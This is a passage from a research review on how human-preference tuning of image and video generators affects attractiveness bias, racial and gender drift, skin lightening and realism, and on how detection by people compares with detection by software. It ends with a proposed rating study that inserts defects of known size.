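If attractive faces looked more real, the bias would be partly a failure to recognise generated images. *Too beautiful to be fake* (Makowski, Te and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this. Its analysis covers 145 people who saw 109 photographs of real faces for half a second each and rated them for attractiveness and other qualities. The researchers then falsely told them that about half the faces were AI-generated and showed the photographs again. Participants judged 44% of the faces fake.

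Men were more likely to judge a face real if they found it attractive, and women if they found it either attractive or unattractive. The relationship was linear only for men and explained about 2% of the variation in answers, although Mannering and colleagues describe it as strong and linear. The analysis included only faces that matched the participant's sexual orientation. Because every face was real, the experiment can show only a shift in how readily people answer "real", not a change in how well they tell real faces from generated ones.

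Other studies do not support a general link between attractiveness and apparent realism. Participants in Miller and colleagues' study took attractiveness as a sign that a face was generated, and PsyPost (2023) reported the same for smooth skin. Ivory and colleagues found that participants who said they relied on attractiveness were neither more accurate nor more likely to answer "real".

People can also prefer a face that they recognise as generated. For their hiring experiment, Alvero and colleagues chose eight generated faces with an average attractiveness of 5.75 out of 7 and eight photographs with an average of 2.99. When participants in the rating study judged which images were real, they were right about these generated faces 79% of the time and about the photographs 78% of the time, a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.6. Sulimani and colleagues also found that people could recognise generated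 faces while finding them more attractive.

The attractiveness bias therefore mainly affects what raters like rather than what they see, but it can still hide defects by outweighing them. A 124-point Elo lead equals a gap of about 0.71 in reward-model scores. By the same calculation as for warm light, that is enough to outweigh any defect that raters detect with a d′ below about 0.6. Most pairs of portraits differ less in attractiveness, so the effect would usually be smaller.

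Substitution requires that generators produce malformed ears or similar errors more often in attractive faces, but none of these studies measured whether they do. In the examples from Mannering and colleagues' tuning experiment, faces became more attractive while artefacts decreased, so attractiveness and image quality can also improve together.

Overly smooth skin is a more likely problem. Alvero and colleagues found that a popular photo app's automatic retouching raised attractiveness scores on one of their automated measures, and they reproduced the effect by smoothing and brightening the skin. But in the experiment by Ivory and colleagues, relying on skin smoothness was associated with better detection of fakes. Raters may therefore choose portraits with smooth skin when asked which they prefer, but treat smooth skin as a sign of a fake when asked which is real.

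## How does preference tuning change who appears in generated images?

When Mannering and colleagues tuned generators on scores that favour attractive faces, the faces also became younger and more often female. Tuning can change their apparent race too. Raters can easily see a person's apparent race and gender, so poor perception does not explain shifts in either. Either raters prefer some groups, or the generator reverts to the people it draws by default.

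Two audits have studied this in detail. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested image generators, and *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traced bias from raters' votes through reward models to video generators. Both audits used software to label the people in the images. Those people do not exist, so "Black" and "White" here refer only to the labels the software assigned.

### Raising the score and watching the face

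Abdel Magid and colleagues tested whether raising an image's score from a reward model changes a person's apparent race when the prompt does not mention race. To raise the score, they adjusted only the starting noise of three fast image generators, in 100 small steps. Prompts that do not mention race rarely produce a diverse set of people, so the researchers first had to find starting noise that did.

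Another generator, FLUX.1-dev, made three reference pictures for each combination of four racial groups, two genders and 15 occupations. The researchers then adjusted the noise in 400 steps until, for example, a neutral prompt for a photo of a doctor produced someone resembling the Black female doctor in the reference pictures. From there, they raised the score with the same prompt. They labeled the results by using CLIP to compare them with photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender.

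With HPS as the reward model, 89.2% of the images that first showed a non-White person ended up showing a White person. The figure was 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP, which was not trained on preference votes. With either HPS or ImageReward, more than 80% of the images of Black people changed to show White people. White people nearly always stayed White. With ImageReward, more than 39% of women also became men.

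These percentages may overstate what happens in ordinary use. The starting noise was unusual, so almost any further adjustment might have returned the generator to its default. However, when the researchers lowered the score, non-White people kept their apparent race more often, and with HPS and ImageReward some people changed to appear Black. The effect therefore depends partly on whether the score is raised or lowered. HPS is also a retrained version of CLIP, which labelled the images, so the two could share errors.

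Mannering and colleagues saw a similar drift when they tuned a faces-only generator on PickScore. They produced 1,000 faces from the same starting noise before and after tuning, and non-White faces often became White.

The direction of the gender drift depends on the reward model. Raising the HPSv2.1 score of 300 faces by adjusting the noise turned 61 men into women and only three women into men, whereas raising the ImageReward score turned many women into men. All 300 faces were White before and after, so that test could not reveal drift away from other groups.

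Raising PickScore also made images more sexual, especially images of women. Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts that named a gender and sometimes a race or activity, such as a woman eating a pizza. When they raised PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The proportion of visible body skin rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, whose unpaid users chose pictures for themselves, so their tastes are a plausible cause.

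The researchers included a control to check how much of this any optimisation would cause. It uses no human data and measures only the fine detail in an image. According to the main text, the control rewards fine detail, but the formula in the supplement rewards its absence, and the results appear only in charts. The comparison between women and men is more informative because both went through the same procedure, though a generator that already tends to sexualise women could produce part of that gap.

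### Scoring matched images

If reward models favour some groups, their scores should differ between images that are alike except for race or gender. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested this on three collections of matched images. One contains only faces, and the other two show people in various occupations and settings. Reward models scored each image for prompts such as "a photo of an honest person". The researchers then fitted the scores with

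$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race}\times\text{gender}) + \epsilon$$

where $s$ is the score in standard deviations and $\epsilon$ is the part that race and gender do not explain. The coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ show how much the score changes with race and gender, and $\beta_3$ shows whether the gender gap differs between racial groups. If a reward model judged only quality and the match with the prompt, all three should be close to zero for well-matched images.

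The reward models HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average and images of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt asked for a "dishonest" person, so they do not simply associate White people with good qualities. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to check whether an image matches its prompt, came closer to that pattern, ranking images of White people highest for positive words but much lower for negative ones.

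Most raters for ImageRewardDB and HPDv2 probably lived in China, so raters' preference for their own group does not explain why Asian people ranked lowest. The ranking may come from the images the raters saw, in which White people may have been better drawn, or from what the networks learned before training on votes.

Occupations produced the largest gender gaps. In the faces-only collection, they accounted for an average of 27 of the 30 prompts with the widest gaps. Reward models tended to give men higher scores for jobs that mostly men hold in the United States, and women higher scores for jobs that mostly women hold. Men also scored higher for many majority-female jobs, but women did not score higher for majority-male ones. The gaps were smaller when the images showed uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because these details were better evidence of the person's job.

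The images are not perfectly matched, as some also differ in earrings, facial hair or background. The faces-only collection is synthetic, so some groups may have scored lower because the generator drew them less accurately. The test shows that scores vary with race and gender, but it cannot fully separate bias from differences in image quality.

### Did raters choose White people, or just see more of them?

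Cai and colleagues first examined the votes in HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic. They kept comparisons of images showing people doing any of 42 things, such as baking or fishing, which left 28,783 from HPDv2 and 14,958 from Pick-a-Pic. In HPDv2, 43% of the people were White, 20% were Indian and 1.4% were Southeast Asian. In Pick-a-Pic, the figures were 40%, 13% and 0.2%. Cai and colleagues describe this as a strong preference for White people.

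But these shares depend on what raters had to choose from. Suppose each image in a pair has a probability $q$ of showing a White person, independently of the other image. When only one of the two does, raters choose it with probability $w$. The share of White people among the chosen images is then

$$S = q^2 + 2q(1-q)\,w$$

If raters have no preference, $w$ is 0.5 and $S$ equals $q$. A share of 43% would mean that raters strongly preferred images of White people if those made up 30% of the available images ($w \approx 0.82$), but preferred images of other groups if they made up half ($w \approx 0.37$). The paper does not give the share of White people among all available images, so we cannot tell from the 43% figure what raters preferred.

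Generators tend to produce more White people in the first place. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 56,000 faces with eight generators released between 2023 and 2025, and most of them over-represented White people. Young Black women made up only 1.3% of faces on average, about a quarter of the share the researchers would expect from an unbiased generator.

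The gender analysis by Cai and colleagues avoids this problem because it counts only pairs in which one image shows a man and the other a woman. In HPDv2, raters favoured men in 18 of the 26 activities with enough such pairs, while in Pick-a-Pic they favoured women in 11 of 18. If a coin toss decided each activity, results at least this lopsided in the same direction would occur about 4% of the time for HPDv2 and 24% for Pick-a-Pic. The evidence for a preference is therefore moderate in HPDv2 and weak in Pick-a-Pic.

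### What the reward models learned

Cai and colleagues next used FLUX to generate 100 images for each combination of activity and ethnic group, and had reward models score the images against prompts that mentioned only "a person". They converted the scores into notional shares that add up to 100% across seven groups, so equal scores would give each group 14.3%. To measure gender preference, they compared the scores of men and women from the same ethnic group.

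| Scoring model | Notional share for White people | Men's average score minus women's, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 16.1% | −0.07 |
| HPSv2.0 | 10.1% | +0.60 |
| HPSv2.1 | 12.4% | −0.10 |
| PickScore | 15.0% | −0.12 |

The other three models started from CLIP. After training on votes, they scored White people lower, relative to other groups, than CLIP did, and the drop was significant for both versions of HPS. This is evidence against the idea that the votes taught these reward models to prefer White people.

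It also conflicts with Abdel Magid and colleagues' finding that HPS ranked White people first. The teams used different images and prompts, so HPS may favour White people only in some situations. The gender results fit the votes better, since HPSv2.0 was trained on HPDv2 and strongly favours men.

### Before and after tuning

Cai and colleagues compared two video generators with versions that other developers had tuned on human preferences. They also tuned a third generator, VCM-VC2, with three different reward models. Each version made ten clips for each of the 42 activities, from prompts that described the subject only as "a person". Three vision-language models labelled the people in the clips. In a check of 400 clips, their labels correlated with human labels at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity.

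The researchers define over-representation as $P_e - \tfrac{1}{7}$, where $P_e$ is the share of clips showing ethnic group $e$. They measure diversity as

$$D = 1 - \sum_e P_e^2$$

This is the chance that two randomly chosen clips show people from different groups.

The published over-representation scores do not fit that definition. The lowest possible score should be −0.143, for a group that never appears, but some scores are as low as −0.43. Each generator's scores add up to zero, which suggests that the researchers subtracted one divided by the number of groups that appeared in its clips, not one seventh. The table therefore includes White people's share of clips recalculated on that basis. Each recalculated share equals a whole number of clips out of 420, which supports this reading.

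| Generator | Published score for White people | Recalculated share of White people | Diversity | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 0.769 | 96.9% | 0.054 | 74% |
| InstructVideo (ModelScope tuned with HPSv2.0) | 0.783 | 98.3% | 0.027 | 76% |
| VideoCrafter-2 | 0.691 | 89.0% | 0.125 | 88% |
| T2V-Turbo (VideoCrafter-2 tuned with HPSv2.1 and two other models) | 0.638 | 88.8% | 0.112 | 92% |
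| VCM-VC2 | 0.641 | 89.0% | 0.143 | 90% |
| VCM-VC2 tuned with HPSv2.0 | 0.367 | 86.7% | 0.126 | 96% |
| VCM-VC2 tuned with HPSv2.1 | 0.429 | 92.9% | 0.098 | 61% |
| VCM-VC2 tuned with PickScore | 0.683 | 88.3% | 0.147 | 69% |

The share of men comes from separate prompts that named an ethnic group but no gender. It is calculated here from the paper's gender score, which is the share of men minus the share of women.

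Over-representation of White people rose slightly from ModelScope to InstructVideo and fell from VideoCrafter-2 to T2V-Turbo, according to the published scores. In the recalculated shares, the second change is a drop of only one clip, from 374 to 373. When VCM-VC2 was tuned with HPSv2.1, the published score fell, but the recalculated share of White people rose from 89% to 93%.

Diversity fell in both existing generators and in two of the three versions that Cai and colleagues tuned, but none of these changes was statistically significant. White people already appeared in about nine in ten clips or more before tuning. These experiments therefore do not show that preference tuning caused the imbalance or consistently makes it worse.

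Gender changed much more. Tuning VCM-VC2 with HPSv2.0 raised the share of men from 90% to 96%, while HPSv2.1 reduced it to 61% and PickScore to 69%. HPSv2.1 had preferred women by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so even a small preference in a reward model can come with a large change in what a generator produces. But T2V-Turbo, whose developers also used HPSv2.1, showed more men after tuning, so the other reward models or the training procedure must matter too.

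Tuning also made a person's apparent identity more consistent within a clip. Cai and colleagues checked 16 frames from each clip and found that the person's ethnic label stayed the same in 57% of clips before tuning with HPSv2.1 and in 83% after. Tuning can thus reduce visible flicker in a person's appearance without increasing the diversity of the people shown.

### Rebuilding the preference data

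Cai and colleagues then tried to steer the gender bias by replacing raters' choices with a fixed rule. They paired FLUX images of men and women from the same ethnic group doing the same activity, which gave 2.94 million pairs. In one dataset the image of the woman always won, and in the other the image of the man did. They added 537,660 pairs from HPDv2 without faces to each dataset and trained a reward model on each.

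Tuning VCM-VC2 with the reward model that preferred men raised the share of men from 90% to 98%, while tuning it with the one that preferred women lowered the share to 65%. The composition of preference data can therefore push a generator in either direction. But even when the votes always favoured women, the tuned generator still produced almost two men for every woman. Tuning with the ordinary HPSv2.1 had brought the share of men slightly below 65%.

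The researchers expected a neutral reward model to leave the generator's existing imbalance in place, so they did not train one. They suggest developers could look for a mixture of the two datasets that produces balanced results. They did not try to steer ethnicity.

### Does the generator draw every group equally accurately?

Neither audit measures whether defects in some groups' faces go unpenalized. The audits show who appears and which groups score higher, but not how accurately the generator draws each group. A generator could show Black people often and still draw them with malformed ears.

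The two problems can still be connected, because raters can penalise only defects in the faces they see. Five of the 420 untuned VCM-VC2 clips showed a Black person, by the recalculated shares, and none did after tuning with either version of HPS. If the developer collected the next round of votes on the tuned clips, raters would have no chance to correct errors in Black people's faces, whether or not the other-race effect weakened their perception.

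A change in who appears can also make a generator look more accurate than it is. If tuning replaces badly drawn people from one group with well-drawn people from another, the overall number of defects falls even though the generator is no better at drawing the first group.

No published study appears to have compared how accurately generators render each group's skin, hair or facial features before and after preference tuning. Studies of finished generators show differences between groups but cannot show whether tuning caused them. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared three generators and found that Google's Imagen 4 Fast produced the lightest and most uniform skin tones.

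That comparison used prompts that don't specify a skin tone. *TrueSkin* (2025) tested whether generators follow a requested one. The older generator SDXL did poorly with dark skin. FLUX.1-dev tended to darken skin when the prompt mentioned braided hair, even if the prompt also specified pale skin.

When a photograph of the person exists, researchers can measure the error directly. A common measure is the distance between two colours, which in its simplest form is

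$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(L_1-L_2)^2 + (a_1-a_2)^2 + (b_1-b_2)^2}$$

where $L$ is lightness, $a$ runs from green to red and $b$ from blue to yellow. Schneider, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *True to Tone?*, used a measure of this kind to compare photographs with computer-rendered virtual humans, and found consistently larger errors for darker skin. Their system is not a preference-tuned generator, but the same measurement would work for one that edits photographs.

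Evidence on hair is more limited. *HairFlow* (2026), a paper on 3D hair modelling, reports that fine curls in Afro-textured hair remain difficult to model, partly because the method can smooth away small details. This difficulty reflects a limitation of the model rather than of human perception.

The most detailed evidence on skin comes from photo editing. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave three image editors 84 portraits, with 20 instructions for each portrait, such as showing the person as a doctor. None of the instructions involved changing race or skin tone. Vision-language models judged that the editors had lightened the skin in 62–71% of the 5,040 results. The figure was 72–75% for Indian and Black people, compared with 44% for White people.

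Describing a person's features in the prompt reduced unwanted changes to their race. For the editor FLUX.2-dev, the average race-change score fell by 1.48 points on a five-point scale for Black people and by 0.06 for White people. The editor could preserve a person's appearance better than it did by default, so an inability to draw some groups does not fully explain the changes.

Human annotators rated the skin lightening as milder than the vision-language models did. On a scale where 3 means no change, the three editors received average scores of 3.46 to 3.64 from the vision-language models on a sample of 500 images, and 3.18 to 3.22 from human annotators on the same images. The vision-language models may exaggerate the change, or people may overlook mild lightening. If people overlook it even when asked about skin tone, their preference votes are unlikely to correct it.

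## Are tuned models realistic, or only realistic to human eyes?

If raters overlook mild skin lightening, tuning on their votes won't correct it, though a colour measurement will still detect it. The same could happen with any defect that raters miss. Tuning would then remove only the errors people notice, so a generator's images would gain more in apparent realism than in fidelity.

### What the hypothesis predicts

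Researchers could test a generator before and after preference tuning, using the same prompts. If tuning makes its images more realistic only to human eyes, people will be worse at telling them from photographs after tuning, but detection software will still identify them and physical measurements will still show errors. For example, people's sensitivity (d′) might fall from 2.0 to 1.0 and a detector's only from 3.0 to 2.8, which would widen the gap between them from 1.0 to 1.8.

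Defects should also persist most in the faces and scenes that raters perceive least precisely, as malformed ears did in the earlier worked example. The gap in detection between people and machines should therefore end up widest there. A wide gap alone is weak evidence, though, because less sensitive viewers lag further behind a detector even before tuning.

Other explanations predict different results, and several of them may be true at once.

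| Explanation | Expected result of a before-and-after test |
|---|---|
| Raters miss the defects | People detect fewer tuned images, but measurements still find errors, mostly where raters are least sensitive |
| The training data are unbalanced | Some groups look more convincing than others before tuning, whoever is looking |
| The generator drifts towards average faces | Single faces look ordinary, but the whole set varies too little |
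| Raters choose what is pleasing over what is real | People may detect more tuned images, and can say what looks wrong |
| The reward model misses faults that raters see | Visible faults survive tuning even though raters would mark them down |

### A gap without any preference tuning

Software can be much better than people at telling generated faces from real ones. In their study of hyperrealism, Miller and colleagues trained a classifier on the average ratings people had given each face for 14 qualities, such as attractiveness and memorability. It correctly sorted 188 of the 200 faces (94%), whereas the best participant in the detection experiment reached 80%.

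The classifier used people's ratings of the faces, not the pictures themselves, so everything it relied on was visible to people. People had misread some of these cues and ignored others, such as how distinctive a face looked. The classifier had learned from labelled examples what each quality indicated, and each rating averaged the impressions of at least 20 people, which removes much of the noise in a single look. The gap between the classifier and people mostly reflects how people interpreted the faces, and is not evidence of a blind spot.

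In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap. They asked 2,203 students to each rate 200 faces, half of them photographs and half generated by StyleGAN2, on a scale from fake to real. The students judged 69% of the generated faces and 67% of the photographs to be real, so their d′ was about zero. A neural network built to detect generated images was right 97% of the time for both kinds. A second program, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in the pixels, was right 79% of the time.

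Preference tuning cannot have caused either gap, because StyleGAN2 never went through it. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network, which learns by producing images that a second network is trained to distinguish from real ones. Even with a network in that role instead of human raters, people were still worse than other automated detectors at detecting its faces.

People did influence the test images in both studies, because researchers had discarded generated faces with obvious artefacts. This selection can widen the gap even though the generator stays the same. To show that tuning widens the gap, researchers have to measure it before and after tuning.

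### Which machine, and which images?

The result also depends on the detector. In a second study by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second clips, half of them deepfakes, and classified 63% of the clips correctly. The better of two detection programs classified 49% correctly. It labelled 83% of the deepfakes as fake, but also 86% of the real clips.

Neither program had been trained on this collection of videos. Detectors often do worse on material unlike their training data, so they might miss a tuned generator's images simply because the style has changed. A lower detection rate after tuning would therefore not prove that the images had fewer defects.

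General-purpose vision-language models can detect AI-generated portraits without special training. In *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 19 of these models 198 of the portraits from Kim and Kim's experiment, along with the four labelled practice images. The best of the 14 models tested in June 2026 only matched people in their twenties and thirties. A month later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached a d′ of 3.13 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 3.41, compared with about 2.4 for young adults.

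The models favoured one answer more than people did. Claude Fable 5 recognised all 132 generated portraits but also mistook 22.7% of the photographs for generated images. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96% of the generated portraits, a higher rate than any group of people, but it also labelled 68% of the photographs "AI", so its d′ was only about 1.3.

The models were also less consistent than a fixed detector. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test with different practice images, about a quarter of the answers changed at least once, partly because of random variation between runs.

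The two leading models evidently picked up information that many people missed. But people were right about 85% of the time on the same portraits, so these generators had not become realistic to human eyes. The researchers had no untuned versions of ChatGPT-4o or Imagen 3, so the models' lead does not show what tuning did.

People and detectors also tend to rely on different parts of an image. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, surveyed 100 people about 52 generated images, asking them to mark one or two places that looked artificial and explain why. The researchers used 16 methods to estimate which areas most influenced four detectors, and compared those areas with the people's marks.

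The overlap was greatest in images without people. When an image contained a person, participants marked the background less often and concentrated on faces and hands. This is consistent with raters leaving background errors uncorrected.

The overlap also varied with the reasons people gave. On a scale where 1 means the marked and influential areas match exactly, it was 0.38 for texture and detail, 0.29 for perspective, light and reflections, and 0.18 for unnatural backgrounds. These are the best results across all detectors and methods, so typical agreement was lower. Low overlap does not by itself show that people missed something wrong with the scene, because the detector may be responding to faint traces of the generation process rather than to a defect.

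### The "AI look"

Some generated images fail in ways that anyone can see. In 2025, developers publicly discussed the "AI look", which includes waxy or shiny skin, saturated colours and blurred backgrounds. On 31 July, Black Forest Labs released a version of its FLUX model, developed with the company Krea, that was meant to avoid this look, according to The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls oversaturated textures "a known issue in text-to-image generation".

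Part of the problem may start before preference tuning. The blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes Krea's finding that LAION-Aesthetics, which developers use to select training images, favours women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright pictures. Krea also argued against tuning on "global" user preference, which combines many people's tastes.

The complaint has persisted. Krea (2026) wrote in the announcement of its next model that image models often produce something "polished, safe, and nice" whatever style the user wants. Some developers now check for the problem during training. *Mage-Flow* (2026) uses a vision-language model to check whether visible skin has pores and slight differences in tone or looks like plastic, and the answer counts towards the reward.

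If people complain about a look, they have noticed it, so a blind spot cannot explain it. The look may even make generated images easier to detect. Participants in the study by Miller and colleagues took smooth skin and attractiveness as signs of a generated face, so tuning that smooths and beautifies faces could make them look less realistic.

*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct human evidence. It introduced SRPO, the method Tencent later used for HunyuanImage 3.0. The researchers tuned FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 in several ways, then had trained annotators rate images from 500 prompts, with five annotators per prompt. The table shows how often the annotators gave the top rating, "excellent".

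| Version of FLUX.1-dev | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

Four ordinary ways of raising the HPSv2.1 score did not make the images look more realistic to people, and three seem to have made them look slightly less realistic. With 500 prompts, chance could explain part of these small drops. DanceGRPO often added excessive gloss and bright edges.

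SRPO calculates two scores for the same image. In one, the prompt includes a desired quality, such as "realistic", and in the other an unwanted one. Training raises the difference:

$$r(x) = f(x)\cdot(C_1 - C_2)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the reward model's internal description of the image $x$, while $C_1$ and $C_2$ are its descriptions of the two prompts. The dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results. A general bias toward reddish images, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the HPSv2 reward model, affects both scores and largely cancels out.

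The annotators also found the SRPO images more attractive, so their taste did not conflict with realism. However, they were trained for the task and may have looked more carefully than the original HPDv2 raters. SRPO left the average HPSv2.1 score unchanged at 0.289, while the four other methods raised it without raising the share of top overall ratings. In this case, the ordinary score was a poor guide to what people liked. HPSv2.1 evidently contained information about realism that ordinary tuning did not use.

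It also matters which denoising steps are tuned. The early steps establish an image's structure, and the later ones refine texture and colour. When Shen and colleagues used PickScore to tune FLUX on only the last quarter of the noise levels, annotators more often singled out its images as too smooth, too saturated or lacking detail. Tuning only the final steps can thus give images a glossy surface even if the raters had no preference for one.

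Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, found that tuning on pairs often made images smoother or less varied in texture. They measured texture with the Laplacian, which compares each pixel's brightness with that of its neighbours:

$$L(x,y) = I(x{+}1,y) + I(x{-}1,y) + I(x,y{+}1) + I(x,y{-}1) - 4\,I(x,y)$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the brightness of the pixel at position $(x,y)$. On perfectly smooth skin, $L$ is close to zero everywhere. Pores and fine hairs make $L$ vary, so more fine detail gives a higher variance. Random noise also raises the variance, so a higher variance does not necessarily mean more realism.

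Chen and colleagues offer an explanation based on the training pairs, not on what raters can see. When both images in a pair are generated, even the preferred one may have artefacts or unnatural colours, so the generator may never be trained on an example of a good image. They instead paired real photographs with copies in which another generator had redrawn the main subject. Tuning on 512 of these pairs gave automated preference scores comparable to or better than those from tuning on 851,000 human-judged pairs, and some of the resulting images had richer texture.

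Preference tuning does not always reduce realism. *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (2026) reports that its tuned version of FLUX was more realistic than the original and had less background blur. Hong and colleagues tuned the much smaller generator Janus-Pro-1B with HPS and raised its benchmark score for realism from 0.36 to 0.45, though visible artefacts remained. Tuning may improve weak generators because they have more obvious faults to fix, and mostly add gloss to stronger ones, but these studies differ in too many ways to establish that.

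### Measuring a whole collection of images

Fidelity can also mean that a collection of generated images has the same range as real photographs. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common measure of this, uses a network trained to recognise objects to convert each image into a list of numbers. It then compares the two collections:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_r \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_r - 2\,(\Sigma_g \Sigma_r)^{1/2}\Big)$$

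The vectors $\mu_g$ and $\mu_r$ are the averages for generated and real images. The matrices $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_r$ describe how the numbers vary together, and $\text{Tr}$ adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. A lower distance means the collections are more alike. With only one number per image, the formula becomes $(\mu_g-\mu_r)^2 + (\sigma_g-\sigma_r)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

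Suppose that number is nose width, and real noses have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One generator gets the average right but has a standard deviation of only 0.5, so it makes too few unusual noses. Another has the right spread but makes noses half a unit too wide on average. Both have a distance of 0.25, although their errors are different. Viewers who take ordinary-looking faces for human, as Miller and colleagues' participants did, would readily accept the first generator's faces if they saw them one at a time.

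A drift towards average faces can therefore make single images more convincing while making the collection less faithful. Doh and Gulati judged by eye that Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced more polished and convincing faces than version 2.1, but with less variety in age. The versions differ in much more than preference tuning, so this comparison does not show that tuning was responsible.

Mannering and colleagues come closer to answering this question, because they followed the same generators through tuning. As predicted attractiveness rose, it varied less from face to face, though partly because the classifier's scores were approaching their maximum.

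If FID rose after tuning, the cause could be less variety, a new style or defects that people miss. Comparing FID with human ratings would help only if researchers could separate these causes. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report FID for their tuning experiments.

Chen and colleagues used DeQA, software that predicts the perceived quality of a single image. When they tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on human choices from Pick-a-Pic, its PickScore rose from 22.42 to 22.70, but its DeQA score fell from 4.09 to 3.96. Both scores rose for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5.

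A fall in DeQA does not prove that there are hidden defects either. On the 202 pairs that people had labelled for Hong and colleagues, DeQA scored the image without artefacts higher in only 104, about as often as expected by chance. MANIQA, another quality measure, did so in 80. Such measures can disagree with people because they fail to detect something that people see.

### The closest before-and-after tests

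No published study appears to have taken a generator's images from before and after preference tuning and measured how well both people and software detect them. Shen and colleagues asked people to rate realism but did not include photographs for them to tell apart from the generated images. *RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared detectability before and after tuning but used GPT-5 instead of human viewers.

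FLUX.1-dev was tuned with PickScore, HPSv2.1, or a reward for escaping two detectors. The images were then tested with Effort, a detector not used in the tuning. GPT-5 scored the realism of single images and also chose the more realistic image from pairs of one generated image and one photograph. The benchmark also included the SRPO version of FLUX.

| Version of FLUX.1-dev | Effort's score for "real", out of 100 | GPT-5's score for single images | Chosen over a photograph by GPT-5 |
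|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.9 | 43.0 | 12.6% |
| Tuned with PickScore | 12.8 | 45.2 | 23.0% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 19.1% |
| SRPO | 24.7 | 81.3 | 40.7% |
| Tuned to escape detectors | 31.7 | 92.8 | 43.4% |

The PickScore result resembles what the hypothesis predicts. After tuning, GPT-5 chose the generated images over photographs more often, and its d′ fell from about 1.6 to 1.0, while Effort recognised the images as generated slightly more easily. Tuning with HPSv2.1 had a similar effect on both measures.

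However, GPT-5 is a poor substitute for human raters here. Tuning with HPSv2.1 lowered GPT-5's scores for single images, yet GPT-5 chose the tuned images over photographs more often. It may have favoured appealing pictures in the paired test even though it was told to judge realism. Ye and colleagues also observed that both reward models pushed images towards cartoonish or artistic styles and left oily-looking skin in portraits, changes that people would probably notice.

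SRPO raised all three measures, although its reward also came from HPSv2.1. Tuning on human preferences can therefore make images harder for both a vision-language model and a separate detector to tell from photographs, if the developer directs the reward towards realism.

Detectors can also disagree about the same generator. In the benchmark by Ye and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 75.6 out of 100 with the detector Forensic-Chat, which looks for visible faults such as greasy skin, but only 5.7 with another detector, Effort. A drop in one detector's score may therefore reflect traces unrelated to malformed ears or impossible shadows.

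The original FLUX may already have gone through some preference tuning, so it may not be a clean baseline. The benchmark contains many portraits, but Ye and colleagues do not separate the results by the apparent race or age of the people in them. Their figures therefore cannot show whether errors persisted most in the faces that raters perceive least precisely.

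## How can a rating study find and correct a blind spot?

In studies of finished generators, researchers cannot count the defects that viewers miss, because nobody has a complete list of the defects in the images. They can avoid this problem by starting with defect-free images and adding defects themselves.

### Inserting defects of known size

The study begins with photographs of people from several groups, with a similar mix of ages, poses and lighting in each group. The researchers copy each photograph and change one thing in the copy by a measured amount. They might move an ear down by 2%, 4% or 8% of the face's height, lighten the skin by a fixed colour difference, or turn a shadow by 20 degrees. Small, local changes matter most. In *AGIDefect-4K* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), annotators outlined the defects in 3,000 generated images, and over 85% of the outlined regions covered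 less than 5% of the picture.

Editing leaves faint traces that can reveal which picture has the flaw, so the researchers should edit the version without the flaw in the same software, for example by moving the ear out of place and back again.

Raters from each group then see the two versions side by side and choose the image they prefer. Everything else, including the question, pay, screen and pace, should match the developer's ordinary rating work. The test pairs appear among ordinary ones so that raters don't start looking for errors. Other raters from the same groups see the same pairs but are asked instead which image contains an error.

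| Raters find the error when asked | Raters prefer the sound image | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| About half the time | About half the time | They cannot see the defect |
| Usually | About half the time | They do not look for it, or do not mind it |
| Usually | Usually | The reward model or the generator fails to learn from the votes |

If raters can find the defect but do not vote against the image that has it, the researchers can point it out and ask the raters whether it matters to them. Some test pairs should also show two different photographs of similar people, because real preference pairs differ in many ways at once.

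The error question has a right answer, so researchers can calculate d′ for every combination of viewers and faces, as in the mask experiments. With two groups, the average advantage for faces of one's own group is

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(d'_{1,1} - d'_{1,2}) + (d'_{2,2} - d'_{2,1})\big]$$

where the first number stands for the viewers' group and the second for the group of the faces. As in other crossed designs, any difference in how visible the defect is on the two groups' faces cancels out.

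### How many judgments?

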